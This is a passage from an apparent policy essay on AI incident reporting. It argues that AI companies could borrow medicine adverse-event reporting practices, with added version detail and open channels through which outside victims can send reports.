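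AI companies could still copy several parts of this system. The clause on sharing new information would fill a gap in the earlier example of biased loan software. Suppose Anthropic heard from another customer that an updated model was treating foreign-sounding names differently. The clause would probably require Anthropic to tell the software firm, because the news could affect what the firm must report. The low threshold for a valid report would also help, since a first notice could be sent before the cause was known. Regulators could send AI companies monthly notices about late reports at little cost.

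Reports about AI would need more detail than reports about medicines. A medicine keeps the same ingredients, so a five-year-old report can still help explain a new case, but a report about a model may be out of date after the next update unless it gives the exact version, the instructions and the tools the model could use. Some AI harms, such as the fraud split across forty businesses, also have no single case to report.

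Patients also know which medicine they took, and they usually have a doctor or pharmacist who knows how to report a reaction. Many victims of AI lack these advantages. Even a defrauded pensioner who suspected that a model was involved might find that the provider's reporting channels are meant for its customers. A contract could require the bank and the provider to accept reports from anyone and forward them to each other, which would at least give outsiders who notice something a way to report it.
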